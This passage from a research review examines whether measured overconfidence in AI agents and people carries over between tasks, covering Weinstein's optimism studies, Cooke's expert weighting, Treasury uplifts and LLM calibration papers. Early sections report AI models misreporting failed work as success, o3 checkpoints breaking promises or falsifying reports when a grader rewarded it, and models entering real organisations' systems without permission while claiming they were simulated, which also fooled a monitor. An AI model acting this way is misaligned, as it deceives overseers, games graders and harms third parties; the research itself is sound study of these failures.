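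If a separate copy of the model reviews the work and finds a fault that the first copy didn't report, the model had the skill to find it. Greenblatt reports that such reviews give a reasonable picture in fairly straightforward cases, which suggests that lack of skill isn't the whole explanation there. On harder work, an agent's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that a failed attempt had succeeded. The write-up may have been misleading, the reviewer may have lacked skill, or both. Cuadron and Gupta found that models judging finished code one solution at a time did barely better than guessing, which supports lack of skill as an explanation.

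The right correction depends on which explanation holds. An agent that can't see its mistakes should overrate its tested and untested patches by about the same amount, provided they are equally hard and similar in other ways. The engineer could then correct its claims about new patches using its record on old ones of similar difficulty. An agent that has learned to look successful may be more careful when it expects a test to expose a false claim. Its record on tested patches could then understate its optimism about untested ones, even when they are equally hard.

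### Models that try to please their grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for direct evidence of reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to follow its developer's intent behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

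The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy's behavior shifts toward what it believes the grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader. The researchers trained the preferences in because a model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt or recognize a test.

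Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the work only by using it. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could succeed by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern.

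The researchers also tested harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while responses to conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, although the rise was weak or uncertain in some tests.

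The study covers only one training run, without safety training, and mostly short coding tasks, so the percentages don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also didn't ask the models how confident they were in their work. The experiment is evidence that reinforcement learning can make honesty depend on the expected reward, but it doesn't measure bias in self-assessments.

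Reward-seeking does not imply optimism either. Suppose an agent has evidence that its patch has a 60% chance of working. If it expects a grader to use the Brier score, it does best by saying 60%. If it expects a grader who likes confident reports, it does better by saying 95%. If it expects one who punishes every false assurance, it may say 30%. When the agent sees no sign of a grader, the study gives no basis for predicting what it will say.

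A reward-seeking agent could therefore have no bias on a set of test questions and a large bias in its ordinary reports. Making the test questions harder or more varied wouldn't reveal this if the agent still recognized them as a test. The company would have to put questions with known answers into ordinary work, in a form the agent can't distinguish from the rest.

### Judging real systems to be simulated

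In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them a connection. Two of the models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, wrongly judged that the real systems they reached were part of a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real but assumed that it had permission.

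To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognized the truth, Anthropic showed separate copies each piece of evidence by itself. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, but during the exercise, the model's written reasoning clearly identified such evidence as real in only 1% of its steps. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the copies had to answer the question, whereas the original didn't address it in 27% of its steps. But in the other 72%, it treated the evidence as part of the simulation. The research model did explicitly investigate the question, and it classified 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a separate copy.

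As in the experiments on authorship, the models judged better in a new context than in the middle of their own work. But here the original context contained much more than evidence of authorship, including a statement that there was no internet access and a long record of earlier conclusions. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world effects less often as it went on. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it did so in up to 88% of its answers to follow-up questions, but the rate later stayed close to zero for long stretches.

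The answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary follow-up questions and 27% when told its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the figure to 1–2% or less when asked why it was continuing despite that risk. Opus 4.7 said it had permission in 75% of its answers, but always conceded that it had none when asked who had given it permission and whether that permission covered a real company's system. Correcting for bias requires a reasonably stable estimate, and in these cases one more question could change the estimate or reverse the answer.

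The models' explanations could mislead a reviewer as well. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning in which the model argued that everything was simulated, compared with about 50% when it couldn't.

In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements, and it doubts that Mythos 5's stated belief was entirely genuine. Tests of the model's internal activations gave weak signs of unstated doubt. However, Mythos 5 mostly stopped when it received an unambiguous message that a system was real, which suggests that the belief, or at least the ability to maintain it, had some effect on its actions.

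Anthropic found no definitive cause, but training with more exercises in respecting boundaries reduced biased reasoning, and its newer models showed less of it. Anthropic also suggests that models may tend to think they are in a simulation because many of their training environments are simulations, where that conclusion is correct.

This makes the error very hard to find with checkable questions. If a model gives a 99% chance that its surroundings are simulated, and every test takes place in a simulation, its signed bias is −1 point. The same answer on a real system would be 99 points too high.

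## Whether optimism carries over between subjects in people

Researchers know much more about how biases carry over from one subject to another in people than in AI models. Psychologists have given the same people tests on unrelated subjects and compared their errors. Risk analysts, survey researchers and governments already use known cases to adjust judgements about unknown ones. Biases may carry over differently in language models, but the human evidence shows which assumptions tend to fail.

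### Weinstein's students and the artefact dispute

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with those of their classmates. Some events were desirable, such as owning a home or living past 80, and others were undesirable, such as lung cancer or a heart attack before 40. On average, the students rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones (*Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, 1980).

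This method doesn't require knowing what later happened to anyone. One student may have a lower risk of lung cancer than the average student, but a whole class can't, so accurate answers should average out to no difference. Many later studies used the same comparison, usually on a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely).

*Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (Harris and Hahn, 2011), which reuses Weinstein's title, showed that unbiased people can produce the same result. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with imaginary people who know their own future. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. The 6% who will get it circle +3, and the other 94% circle −1. The average is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, which looks like optimism although everyone is right. For the average to be zero,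 the 6% would have to answer nearly +16, but the scale stops at +3.

Two other effects work in the same direction. A small sample is more likely to contain too few of the rare cases than too many. People also tend to overestimate how common rare diseases are, and most have some evidence, such as a healthy family history, that puts them below this inflated average.

All three effects create more apparent optimism about bad events the rarer those events are, and they create apparent pessimism about rare good events. Real optimism would raise people's estimates for both rare and common good events. *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* (Kruger and Burrus, 2004) found apparent optimism about common good events and rare bad ones, but pessimism about rare good events and common bad ones. Kruger and Burrus attributed this pattern to egocentrism, meaning that people consider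 their own low chance of a rare event and forget that everyone else's is low too. This is an error, but not wishful thinking. Harris and colleagues then ran five studies that controlled for the statistical effects and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

In *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013), Weinstein and three colleagues had replied to the earlier criticism. They argued that it applies mainly to studies that compare a group's average answer with zero, and that even for those studies it is less damaging than it looks. It mostly does not apply to studies that compare people's forecasts with what happened to them.

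However, knowing the outcomes doesn't remove every artefact. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, asked American football fans to pick the winners of ten games. On average, the fans picked their favorite teams to win 0.98 games, about 0.2 more than those teams won. This gap could be wishful thinking, but it could also appear without any optimism if fans mostly support strong teams. An unbiased fan whose team has a 60% chance of winning each game should pick it every time, and will overestimate its wins by an average of 0.4 per game. Asking for probabilities instead of picks would have avoided this problem.

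### Whether the same people are overconfident on every subject

Klayman, Soll and colleagues found in *Overconfidence* (1999) that people's bias varied with the subject and the type of question, but that some people were consistently more overconfident than others. According to Li and colleagues, the correlations between people's results on different tests were around 0.5. West and Stanovich (1997) found weaker correlations, between 0.07 and 0.24, between overconfidence about general knowledge and overconfidence about sliding pennies into a target zone.

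Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, tested whether people who are overconfident about general knowledge are also overconfident about what they have witnessed. Jurors trust confident witnesses, although confidence is only a weak guide to accuracy. If overconfidence carried over between subjects, a court could measure a witness's overconfidence with a quiz and allow for it when judging the testimony. In the first experiment, 117 students answered 46 general-knowledge questions and, some days later, 46 questions about two people who had spoken to their class. The students were overconfident by 16 percentage points on general knowledge and by 19 on what they had witnessed. The correlation between students' overconfidence on the two sets of questions was 0.34, and in a second experiment with 96 people it was 0.17.

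The average bias carried over almost perfectly, but a student's bias on the quiz was a weak predictor of that student's bias as a witness. Suppose that individual biases have the same standard deviation, σ, on both subjects, and that r is the correlation between them. A court that subtracts the average witness's bias from everyone's confidence leaves errors with a variance of σ². If it also subtracts the full amount by which each witness's quiz bias differed from the quiz average, the variance becomes 2(1 − r)σ², which is lower only if r is above 0.5. With r at 0.34, the variance is 1.32σ², so the personal correction makes the errors larger. The best correction subtracts only 34% of the difference and reduces the standard deviation of the errors by 6%.

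Average bias can also change while people keep roughly the same rank. In *Stability and variability in the realism of confidence judgments over time*, Jonsson and Allwood (2003) gave 79 Swedish high-school students a vocabulary test and a test of logical and spatial reasoning on three occasions, two weeks apart. Students who were more overconfident than others on one vocabulary test tended to be so on the next. The group's average bias was −3, −3 and +1 points on vocabulary, but +10, +12 and +13 on reasoning, so subtracting the vocabulary bias would not have reduced the error on the reasoning test. The hard-easy effect explains little of this difference, since students got 46–50% of the vocabulary questions and 43–46% of the reasoning questions right. Jonsson and Allwood had predicted higher confidence on the reasoning test, arguing that solving a problem in several steps brings more information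 to mind, which makes people feel surer whether or not the information is correct.

Li and colleagues found an even larger change. They asked 138 people to guess the weights of ten people in photographs and identify ten blurred images, choosing between two options for each. After each task, participants estimated how many they had got right. They overestimated their score by 3.6 on the weights and underestimated it by 3.2 on the images. They expected to get 2.4 images right, although random guessing would average 5.

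The kind of stability that matters depends on the decision. A company choosing between two agents needs only their ranking by optimism to carry over between subjects, but an engineer who wants to correct one agent's stated 90% confidence needs the size of its bias to carry over.

### Whether overconfidence is a trait

Confidence is more consistent across subjects than overconfidence is. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* reports correlations of 0.21 to 0.39 between people's average confidence on most pairs of four tasks, which tested memory, vision and planning-related skills. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* compared about 470 people's results on two tasks. It found a correlation of 0.52 for overall confidence but only 0.09 for metacognitive efficiency, which is how well people's confidence separates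 their right answers from their wrong ones given their skill at the task. Noisier measurement of metacognitive efficiency may explain part of that difference. Stable confidence doesn't imply stable overconfidence, because accuracy varies between subjects.

In their first study, Li and colleagues gave 381 baseball fans three tasks: predicting games, solving visual puzzles and guessing weights. Between pairs of tasks, the correlations in how much people overestimated their scores were 0.22, 0.15 and −0.01. The correlations were much higher, at 0.68 on average, for a measure of excessive certainty that compared the spread of scores people expected among all participants with the true spread. But the true spread was the same for everyone, so this shows only that people who expected a narrow spread on one task tended to expect one on another.

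The form of the question made a large difference to how certain people appeared, too. In another study, 242 people rated their certainty about an estimate, bet on that same estimate, gave a 90% interval for it and assigned a probability to each possible score. The average correlation between these measures of certainty was 0.11, compared with 0.46 in a simulation of people whose answers were equally noisy but reflected a coherent underlying belief. Li and colleagues suspect that most people have only a vague sense of certainty and make up an answer to suit the question.

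Other researchers consider overconfidence a trait. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, developed the blurred-image test as a general measure of it. People see each image for a quarter of a second and do little better than chance, so differences in their confidence can't simply reflect differences in skill. The two camps then agreed on a joint test and registered their predictions in advance. In *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, they gave 942 Americans several tasks on which success was essentially random and found robust correlations in confidence across the tasks. Li and colleagues, some of whom worked on the joint test, caution that using the same type of confidence question throughout may have inflated the correlations.

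Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, also argue for a stable "core overconfidence" that appears across subjects and over time, though they acknowledge that correlations between individual measures tend to be modest. Modest correlations are compatible with a real trait, but they make it a poor basis for correcting a particular claim. If overconfidence on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.15, about what Li and colleagues found for overestimation, averaging results over 20 tasks would give a fairly reliable measure of a person's general tendency (a reliability of 0.78). But even a perfect measure of that tendency would have a correlation of only √0.15, or 0.39, with the person's overconfidence on one new task, and would explain 15% of the variance.

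### Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions

Risk analysts often need estimates that nobody can check in time, such as how fast a pollutant would spread after an accident. Roger Cooke's classical model, which he set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), tests each expert on seed questions from the same field and gives more weight to those who do well.

For every quantity, an expert states a value with a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a value with a 95% chance of being too high. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, and the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With s for the observed shares, p for the expected shares and N for the number of seed questions, the analyst calculates

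2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

and finds the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the expert's calibration score.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. The true values fall into expert A's four ranges 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, and into expert B's 3, 2, 2 and 3 times. A's calibration score is 0.83. B's 90% intervals missed six of the ten true values, and B's calibration score is 0.002. The model multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions. Even if B's information score is twice A's, A gets about 230 times as much weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. The final estimate is the weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions.

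Cooke's method doesn't correct experts' biases. An expert whose median is too low on all ten questions, with the truth always between the median and the upper value, scores 0.001, as does an expert who is too high in the same way. Shifting their estimates might make both useful, but the method gives them almost no weight. It also needs several experts, and a company with one coding agent has no other expert to give the weight to.

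Cooke's early evidence came from testing the weights on the same seed questions that had determined them, which favors the method. The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected to this in 2008. He left out one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others, and tested the combined forecast on the question he left out. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, and chance alone would produce at least 9 about one time in five. Cooke replied that Clemen's test is biased against performance weights, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who did worst on it, and the test then scores their answers to that question.

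Colson and Cooke (2017) ran a larger test on 33 newer studies, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them. Performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 26 studies. The gain came from narrower distributions, but on the test questions the performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones.

For the method to work, experts who do better on the seed questions must also do better on the questions that matter. The size of their errors can change as long as the ranking roughly holds, whereas subtracting signed bias requires the size to carry over too. But these tests only use some seed questions to predict performance on others. Analysts rarely learn the true values of the quantities they want to know, so whether the ranking carries over to those quantities remains mostly untested.

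### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers face a different problem because people use the same words for different things. Gary King, Christopher Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although only Mexico had competitive elections.

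The researchers also asked everyone to rate the people described in several short passages, called anchoring vignettes. One described a man without clean drinking water who can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say in government below his. King and colleagues then replaced each self-rating with its position relative to that respondent's vignette ratings, which reversed the order of the two countries.

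This correction assumes that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes (response consistency). It also assumes that everyone understands each vignette in the same way, apart from random error (vignette equivalence). If Chinese readers imagined that the man had influential relatives and Mexican readers didn't, the comparison would fail even if everyone used the scale consistently.

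Tests of the assumptions have had mixed results. King and colleagues compared ratings of eyesight in China and Slovakia with eye-chart tests. The uncorrected self-ratings were almost the same in both countries, but the eye charts and the corrected ratings both showed that the Chinese respondents saw less well. Van Soest and colleagues (2011) compared students' ratings of their own drinking with how much they reported drinking, and the results supported response consistency. But Bago d'Uva and colleagues (2011) rejected both assumptions for older people's ratings of their memory and mobility in England, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for the memory ratings.

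The engineer could try something similar by having her agent rate a few old patches with known faults on the same scale as its new patch. Response consistency would be doubtful, since Khullar and colleagues found that models rate the same work more favorably when it appears to be their own. The method also corrects only for how the rater uses the scale. A man who wrongly believes his eyesight is perfect will rate it above every vignette, and the method won't correct his mistake. It also won't correct an agent that sincerely expects a faulty patch to work.

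### The UK Treasury's uplifts

The UK Treasury's correction is the closest to subtracting a signed bias. Public projects usually cost more than their planners estimate, so the Treasury tells departments to raise the estimates by a percentage based on past overruns. The percentages come from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 review of 50 large projects. The starting increase for capital costs is 24% for standard buildings, 66% for unusual civil engineering projects such as tunnels, and 200% for equipment and development. A tunnel estimated at £100 million therefore goes into the appraisal at £166 million. Planners may reduce the increase, for the tunnel to as little as 6%, if they show they have dealt with the causes of earlier overruns.

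The Treasury calls this a correction for optimism bias, but it measures only the overrun. Planners may have been too optimistic, or they may have kept the estimate low to win funding. The uplift works equally well in both cases, provided the same causes affect the new project as strongly.

An average uplift still leaves many projects over budget. In 2004, the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI gave the Department for Transport a full range of past overruns instead. For rail projects, planners needed to add 40% to the estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance. On a proposed Edinburgh tram line with a base cost of £255 million, those uplifts give budgets of £357 million and £400 million.

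The new project must resemble the old ones in type, and its estimate must come from a similar process. If planners have already included a reserve for surprises that earlier estimates lacked, the uplift covers the same risk twice. If they cut their estimates because they know the Treasury will add 66%, the uplift will be too small. Choosing the comparison group is also difficult. Mott MacDonald's 50 projects fall into six types, or about eight per type, so each type's average is uncertain, and a narrower group would contain even fewer projects.

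The Treasury can discover such errors because every completed project has a final cost. If tunnels start to overrun by 30% instead of 66%, officials can lower the uplift. A company has no comparable figure for an agent's untested patches, so it could keep applying the wrong correction to them indefinitely.

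## Whether miscalibration carries over between tasks in language models

Researchers can study transfer more thoroughly in language models than in people, because one model will answer thousands of questions on any subject. The results depend on what is supposed to carry over. A company could subtract the signed bias it measured on old patches from other claims. It could fit an intercept and slope to the old patches and apply them elsewhere. Or it could train a model to predict its own accuracy on questions with known answers and hope that the ability extends to other questions. One of these can carry over without the others. For example, a trained model might still rank its answers well in a new subject while stating probabilities that are all 20 points too high.

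### Eleven models on six kinds of question

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Five sets covered true-or-false trivia, science questions, SAT reading questions, logic puzzles from the US law-school admission test, and estimates of how long people would live. In the sixth, the researchers showed each model an answer, told the model that the answer was its own, and asked how likely it was to be correct. About half of those answers were deliberately false.

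Across all the questions, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy 79%. Subtracting accuracy from confidence for each model and set gives these signed biases, in percentage points:

| Model | Trivia | Science | Reading | Logic | Lifespans | Judging a given answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | +12 | −10 | −21 | +38 | +27 | +37 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +12 | −5 | −14 | +39 | −1 | +8 |
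| Claude Sonnet 4 | +8 | −5 | −16 | +26 | −4 | +44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +10 | −11 | −22 | +29 | +10 | +15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +11 | −4 | −7 | +4 | +3 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +15 | −3 | −10 | +1 | +10 | +8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +14 | −2 | −6 | +1 | 0 | +8 |
| GPT-4o | +8 | −5 | −14 | +50 | +5 | +24 |
| o3 | −3 | −15 | −22 | −15 | 0 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17 | +3 | +2 | +55 | +11 | +19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +12 | −1 | −6 | +51 | +19 | +12 |

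Every model except Llama 3.1 8B was overconfident on some question sets and underconfident on others. The question set accounts for about 53% of the variance in these biases and the model for about 16%. The remaining 30% or so comes from particular combinations of model and question set, along with some sampling error. OptimismBench's analysis had no term for such combinations, which account for more of the variance here than the model does.

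The models' ranking by bias is only loosely similar from one set to another. The rank correlation between two sets (1 if the models come in the same order on both, 0 if the orders are unrelated) averages 0.35 over the 15 possible pairs. It is 0.99 for science and reading, but −0.18 for trivia and judging a given answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 had one of the smallest biases on trivia and the largest when it judged answers.

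These figures allow a direct test of the method. Subtracting a model's bias on one set from its confidence on another shrinks the average error in only about a third of the 330 possible cases, and the typical bias (the root mean square) grows from 19 points to 25. Subtracting a model's average bias on the other five sets works better, but the typical bias is still 19 points, no better than with no correction.

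It works much better to ignore the model's own record and subtract the average bias of the other ten models on the same questions, which reduces the typical bias to 13 points. The kind of question a model faced therefore predicts its bias better than its bias on other kinds of questions does. But this correction requires the answers to the questions at issue, so it can't help with claims that nobody can check.

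Despite the near-perfect match between science and reading, most models were two or three times as underconfident on reading as on science. Correcting the reading answers with the science bias helps 10 of the 11 models, but correcting the science answers with the reading bias makes eight of them worse. A correction is safer when it comes from the set with the smaller bias, but a company can't tell which set that is if it knows only one of the biases.

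Much of this variation comes from difficulty. On the logic puzzles, four models got about 96% right, and their biases ranged from −15 to +4 points. The other seven got between 29% and 45% right and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. The researchers kept only the 86 puzzles that every model answered in a usable form, so each figure could be off by several points, but the gap between the two groups is much larger than that.

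### The same subject at different difficulties

The lifespan questions, which Michael and colleagues call LifeEval, vary in difficulty but are all on the same subject. A question might describe an American man who has lived to at least 25 and ask at what age he will die. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the correct probability for any guess, so the researchers could check the stated probability without knowing when any particular person died.

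When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. Within 20 years, the figures were 81% and 92%. Changing one number in the question moved the bias from +25 points to −12. A company that measured the bias on the hardest version and subtracted it from the models' confidence on the easiest would triple the error.

Some models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than others. Michael and colleagues measured how fast each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence fully adjusted to difficulty and 1 means that it didn't change. Claude Haiku 3 scored 1.00 and GPT-4o 0.60, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.18 and DeepSeek-R1 0.05. The five models sold as reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the other six 0.73. If a model scores near zero, its bias at one level of difficulty is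 a good guide to its bias at another.

DeepSeek-R1 may have memorized the life tables, which makes its result less impressive. Another model checked the written reasoning and found strong evidence of memorization in 72% of DeepSeek-R1's responses, but in almost none of Sonnet 3.7's. Sonnet's score is therefore better evidence that newer models can adjust their confidence to difficulty. However, difficulty is unusually obvious in the lifespan questions, because a one-year margin is clearly narrower than a 20-year one. A coding agent has no equally clear sign that one bug is harder than another.

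Bias can also change with the role a model is given, even when the questions stay the same. Xu and colleagues had models answer as an expert or a layperson, or as people of different races, genders and ages. The models' confidence followed stereotypes about these groups, but the models' accuracy stayed the same. An agent whose instructions describe it as a senior engineer may therefore have a different bias than the same model without that description. A company should at least measure the bias under the same instructions it uses when applying the correction.

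### Football, Oscars, drawings and trivia

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) used more varied tasks and compared chatbots with people. Participants predicted the winners of American football games and Academy Awards, guessed what hand-drawn sketches showed, and answered two sets of trivia questions, one about general knowledge and one about a single university. The answers to the university questions, such as whether the women's basketball team had better grades than the men's, weren't available online.

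After each task, the participants estimated how many answers they had got right. Dividing the average error by the number of questions gives these biases, in percentage points:

| Task | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football games | +1 | +9 | | | −2 |
| Academy Awards | +7 | 0 | | | +7 |
| Sketches | +18 | +67 | | | +2 |
| General trivia | +15 | +30 | −5 | +2 | −8 |
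| University trivia | +22 | +12 | +3 | +11 | +4 |

Most of the columns mix several versions of a model, because the researchers used whichever version was free at the time. ChatGPT was GPT-3.5 for the football and the awards, GPT-4 for the sketches and GPT-4o for the trivia. Only four comparisons involve the same version on two tasks. GPT-3.5's bias was +1 on the football and +7 on the awards. Between the two trivia sets, GPT-4o's bias rose from +15 to +22 and Claude Haiku 3.5's from +2 to +11. Gemini 1.5 Flash's was +67 on the sketches and +30 on general trivia. The bias kept the same sign in all four comparisons, which is more encouraging than the results of Michael and colleagues, but its size often changed a lot. Subtracting Haiku's bias on general trivia would have removed only about a fifth of its bias on the university questions.

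The small samples make the first two rows especially uncertain. Each chatbot predicted the football games once a week for nine or ten weeks and the awards only 15 times. With so few runs, a bias of 7 points on the awards isn't clearly different from zero.

Bias can change within a single task, as it did with the sketches. Before starting, Gemini expected to recognize about 10 of the 20 sketches. It recognized fewer than one on average, but afterwards estimated that it had recognized 14. Its bias rose from 46 to 67 points, and GPT-4's rose from 4 to 18. People's estimates improved slightly after the task. Measuring the models' bias on their forecasts would have badly understated the bias in their reports after the work, which are the kind the engineer receives with her patch.

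### When a fitted rule meets new questions

A fitted rule can correct more than an average because it adjusts high and low forecasts differently, and it can also work on claims that contain no numbers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how confident a statement would sound to readers, then adjusted the estimate with an intercept and slope. Another model rewrote the statement with a more suitable phrase, such as "probably". This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions of the kind used to fit the rule. A similar method could change an agent's "this should fix the bug" into a claim of the right strength, provided the rule also holds for the new patch.

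In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rule fitted on one set of questions suits another. They fitted rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and applied them to a harder set, GSMHard, and also did the reverse. Llama 3.1 8B got 82% of the easier problems right and 35% of the harder ones. Qwen3-4B got 94% and 70%. The confidence score was the average probability that the model gave to the pieces of text in its final answer. This score was usually close to 100% on both sets.

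They tried two kinds of rule. Isotonic regression can fit any curve on which higher scores never lead to lower probabilities. Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, by which it divides the model's raw scores for each possible next piece of text. The calibration errors before and after each transferred rule were roughly:

| Model | Rule fitted on | Applied to | No correction | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
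|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | easier | harder | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Llama | harder | easier | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Qwen | easier | harder | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen | harder | easier | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The rules from the easier problems always helped on the harder ones, but the rules from the harder problems usually made calibration worse on the easier ones. Subtraction predicts most of this. Llama's bias was about +17 points on the easier set and +62 on the harder one. Subtracting 17 from 62 leaves 45 points of overconfidence, which is an improvement, but subtracting 62 from 17 leaves 45 points of underconfidence, which is much worse than the original 17. The more flexible rule had the same problem because the model's scores were nearly the same on both sets, so they gave little indication of whether a problem was from the easier or harder set.

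Untested work is often harder than tested work, so the favorable direction may be the relevant one for the engineer. But even in that direction, the transferred rules left most of the error. Rules fitted on some of the harder problems cut Llama's error on others from the same set from 0.62 to less than 0.1. Ma and colleagues found that 50 examples of the right kind were often enough for a large improvement. If a company can have experts check 50 of its untested patches, that will probably help more than thousands of results from easier patches.

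Rules carried over even less reliably between models. Applying Qwen's temperature rule to Llama's answers on the easier problems raised the calibration error from 0.17 to 0.82. Llama's accuracy was also 0.82, so the rule must have reduced its confidence to almost zero. Qwen's scores needed dividing by 3.9 and Llama's by only 1.8, and dividing by the larger number apparently spread most of Llama's probability over thousands of irrelevant pieces of text. On the harder problems, a similar rule from Qwen lowered Llama's error from 0.62 to 0.30, only slightly better than the 0.35 that would result from giving every answer a probability of zero.

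### When higher confidence means a worse answer

All of these rules assume that an answer with a higher score is at least as likely to be correct as one with a lower score. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) that this can be true of one set of factual questions but not another. They computed ten measures of confidence for models answering general trivia, science questions and questions about obscure people and things.

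One measure for Qwen-3-4B was the probability the model gave to its whole answer. Its AUROC was 0.74 on trivia and 0.70 on science, so correct answers tended to have higher probabilities. On the obscure questions it was 0.33, so wrong answers usually had higher probabilities than correct ones. A rule fitted on the obscure questions could reverse the order and raise the AUROC to 0.69. A rule fitted on the trivia would keep the order, because higher probabilities did go with correct answers there.

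The calibration of stated confidence also varied between question sets. Qwen's calibration error was 57 points on the science questions and 21 on the obscure ones, while Gemma-2-9B's was 44 and 63, so Qwen was worse calibrated than Gemma on science but much better on obscure facts. Both sets ask for short factual answers, and they are far more alike than trivia and a claim about a patch.

Srey and colleagues call this proxy failure. Most measures of confidence describe how a model behaves, for instance how sharply it favors one continuation over others, and such behavior is only a proxy for being right. They prove that if a score carries little information about correctness, its AUROC must be close to 0.5. Specifically, with I for the mutual information between the score and correctness (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) and p for the share of correct answers,

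|AUROC − 0.5| ≤ √(I / (2p(1 − p)))

If half the answers are correct and the mutual information is 0.01, the AUROC can't be above 0.64. The same score may be informative on questions a company can check but nearly useless on those it can't, and the company couldn't tell this from the scores alone.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Developers can train a model to make better estimates instead of correcting its estimates afterwards. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what ten small open models learned from such training. Before answering each multiple-choice question, the models predicted how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. Whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, appeared only in the test.

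Before training, the models' stated probabilities were almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on the test topics was 0.73, and it had risen for every model and every set of questions. Part of this rise may come from a change in method, because the researchers asked the models to state the first estimates in words but read the later ones from their internal activations. The researchers also presented the questions as plain text, without the conversational format that chat models are trained on, which may have made the first estimates unusually poor.

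The more important finding concerns what the trained estimates measured. A model can be consistent without being right. Yax and colleagues defined consistency as

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's answers, −Σ p ln p, with p for the probability of each option. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it always picks the same one. Suppose that a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88. If the favored option is correct, its accuracy on that question is 0.97, but if another option is correct, its accuracy is only 0.01.

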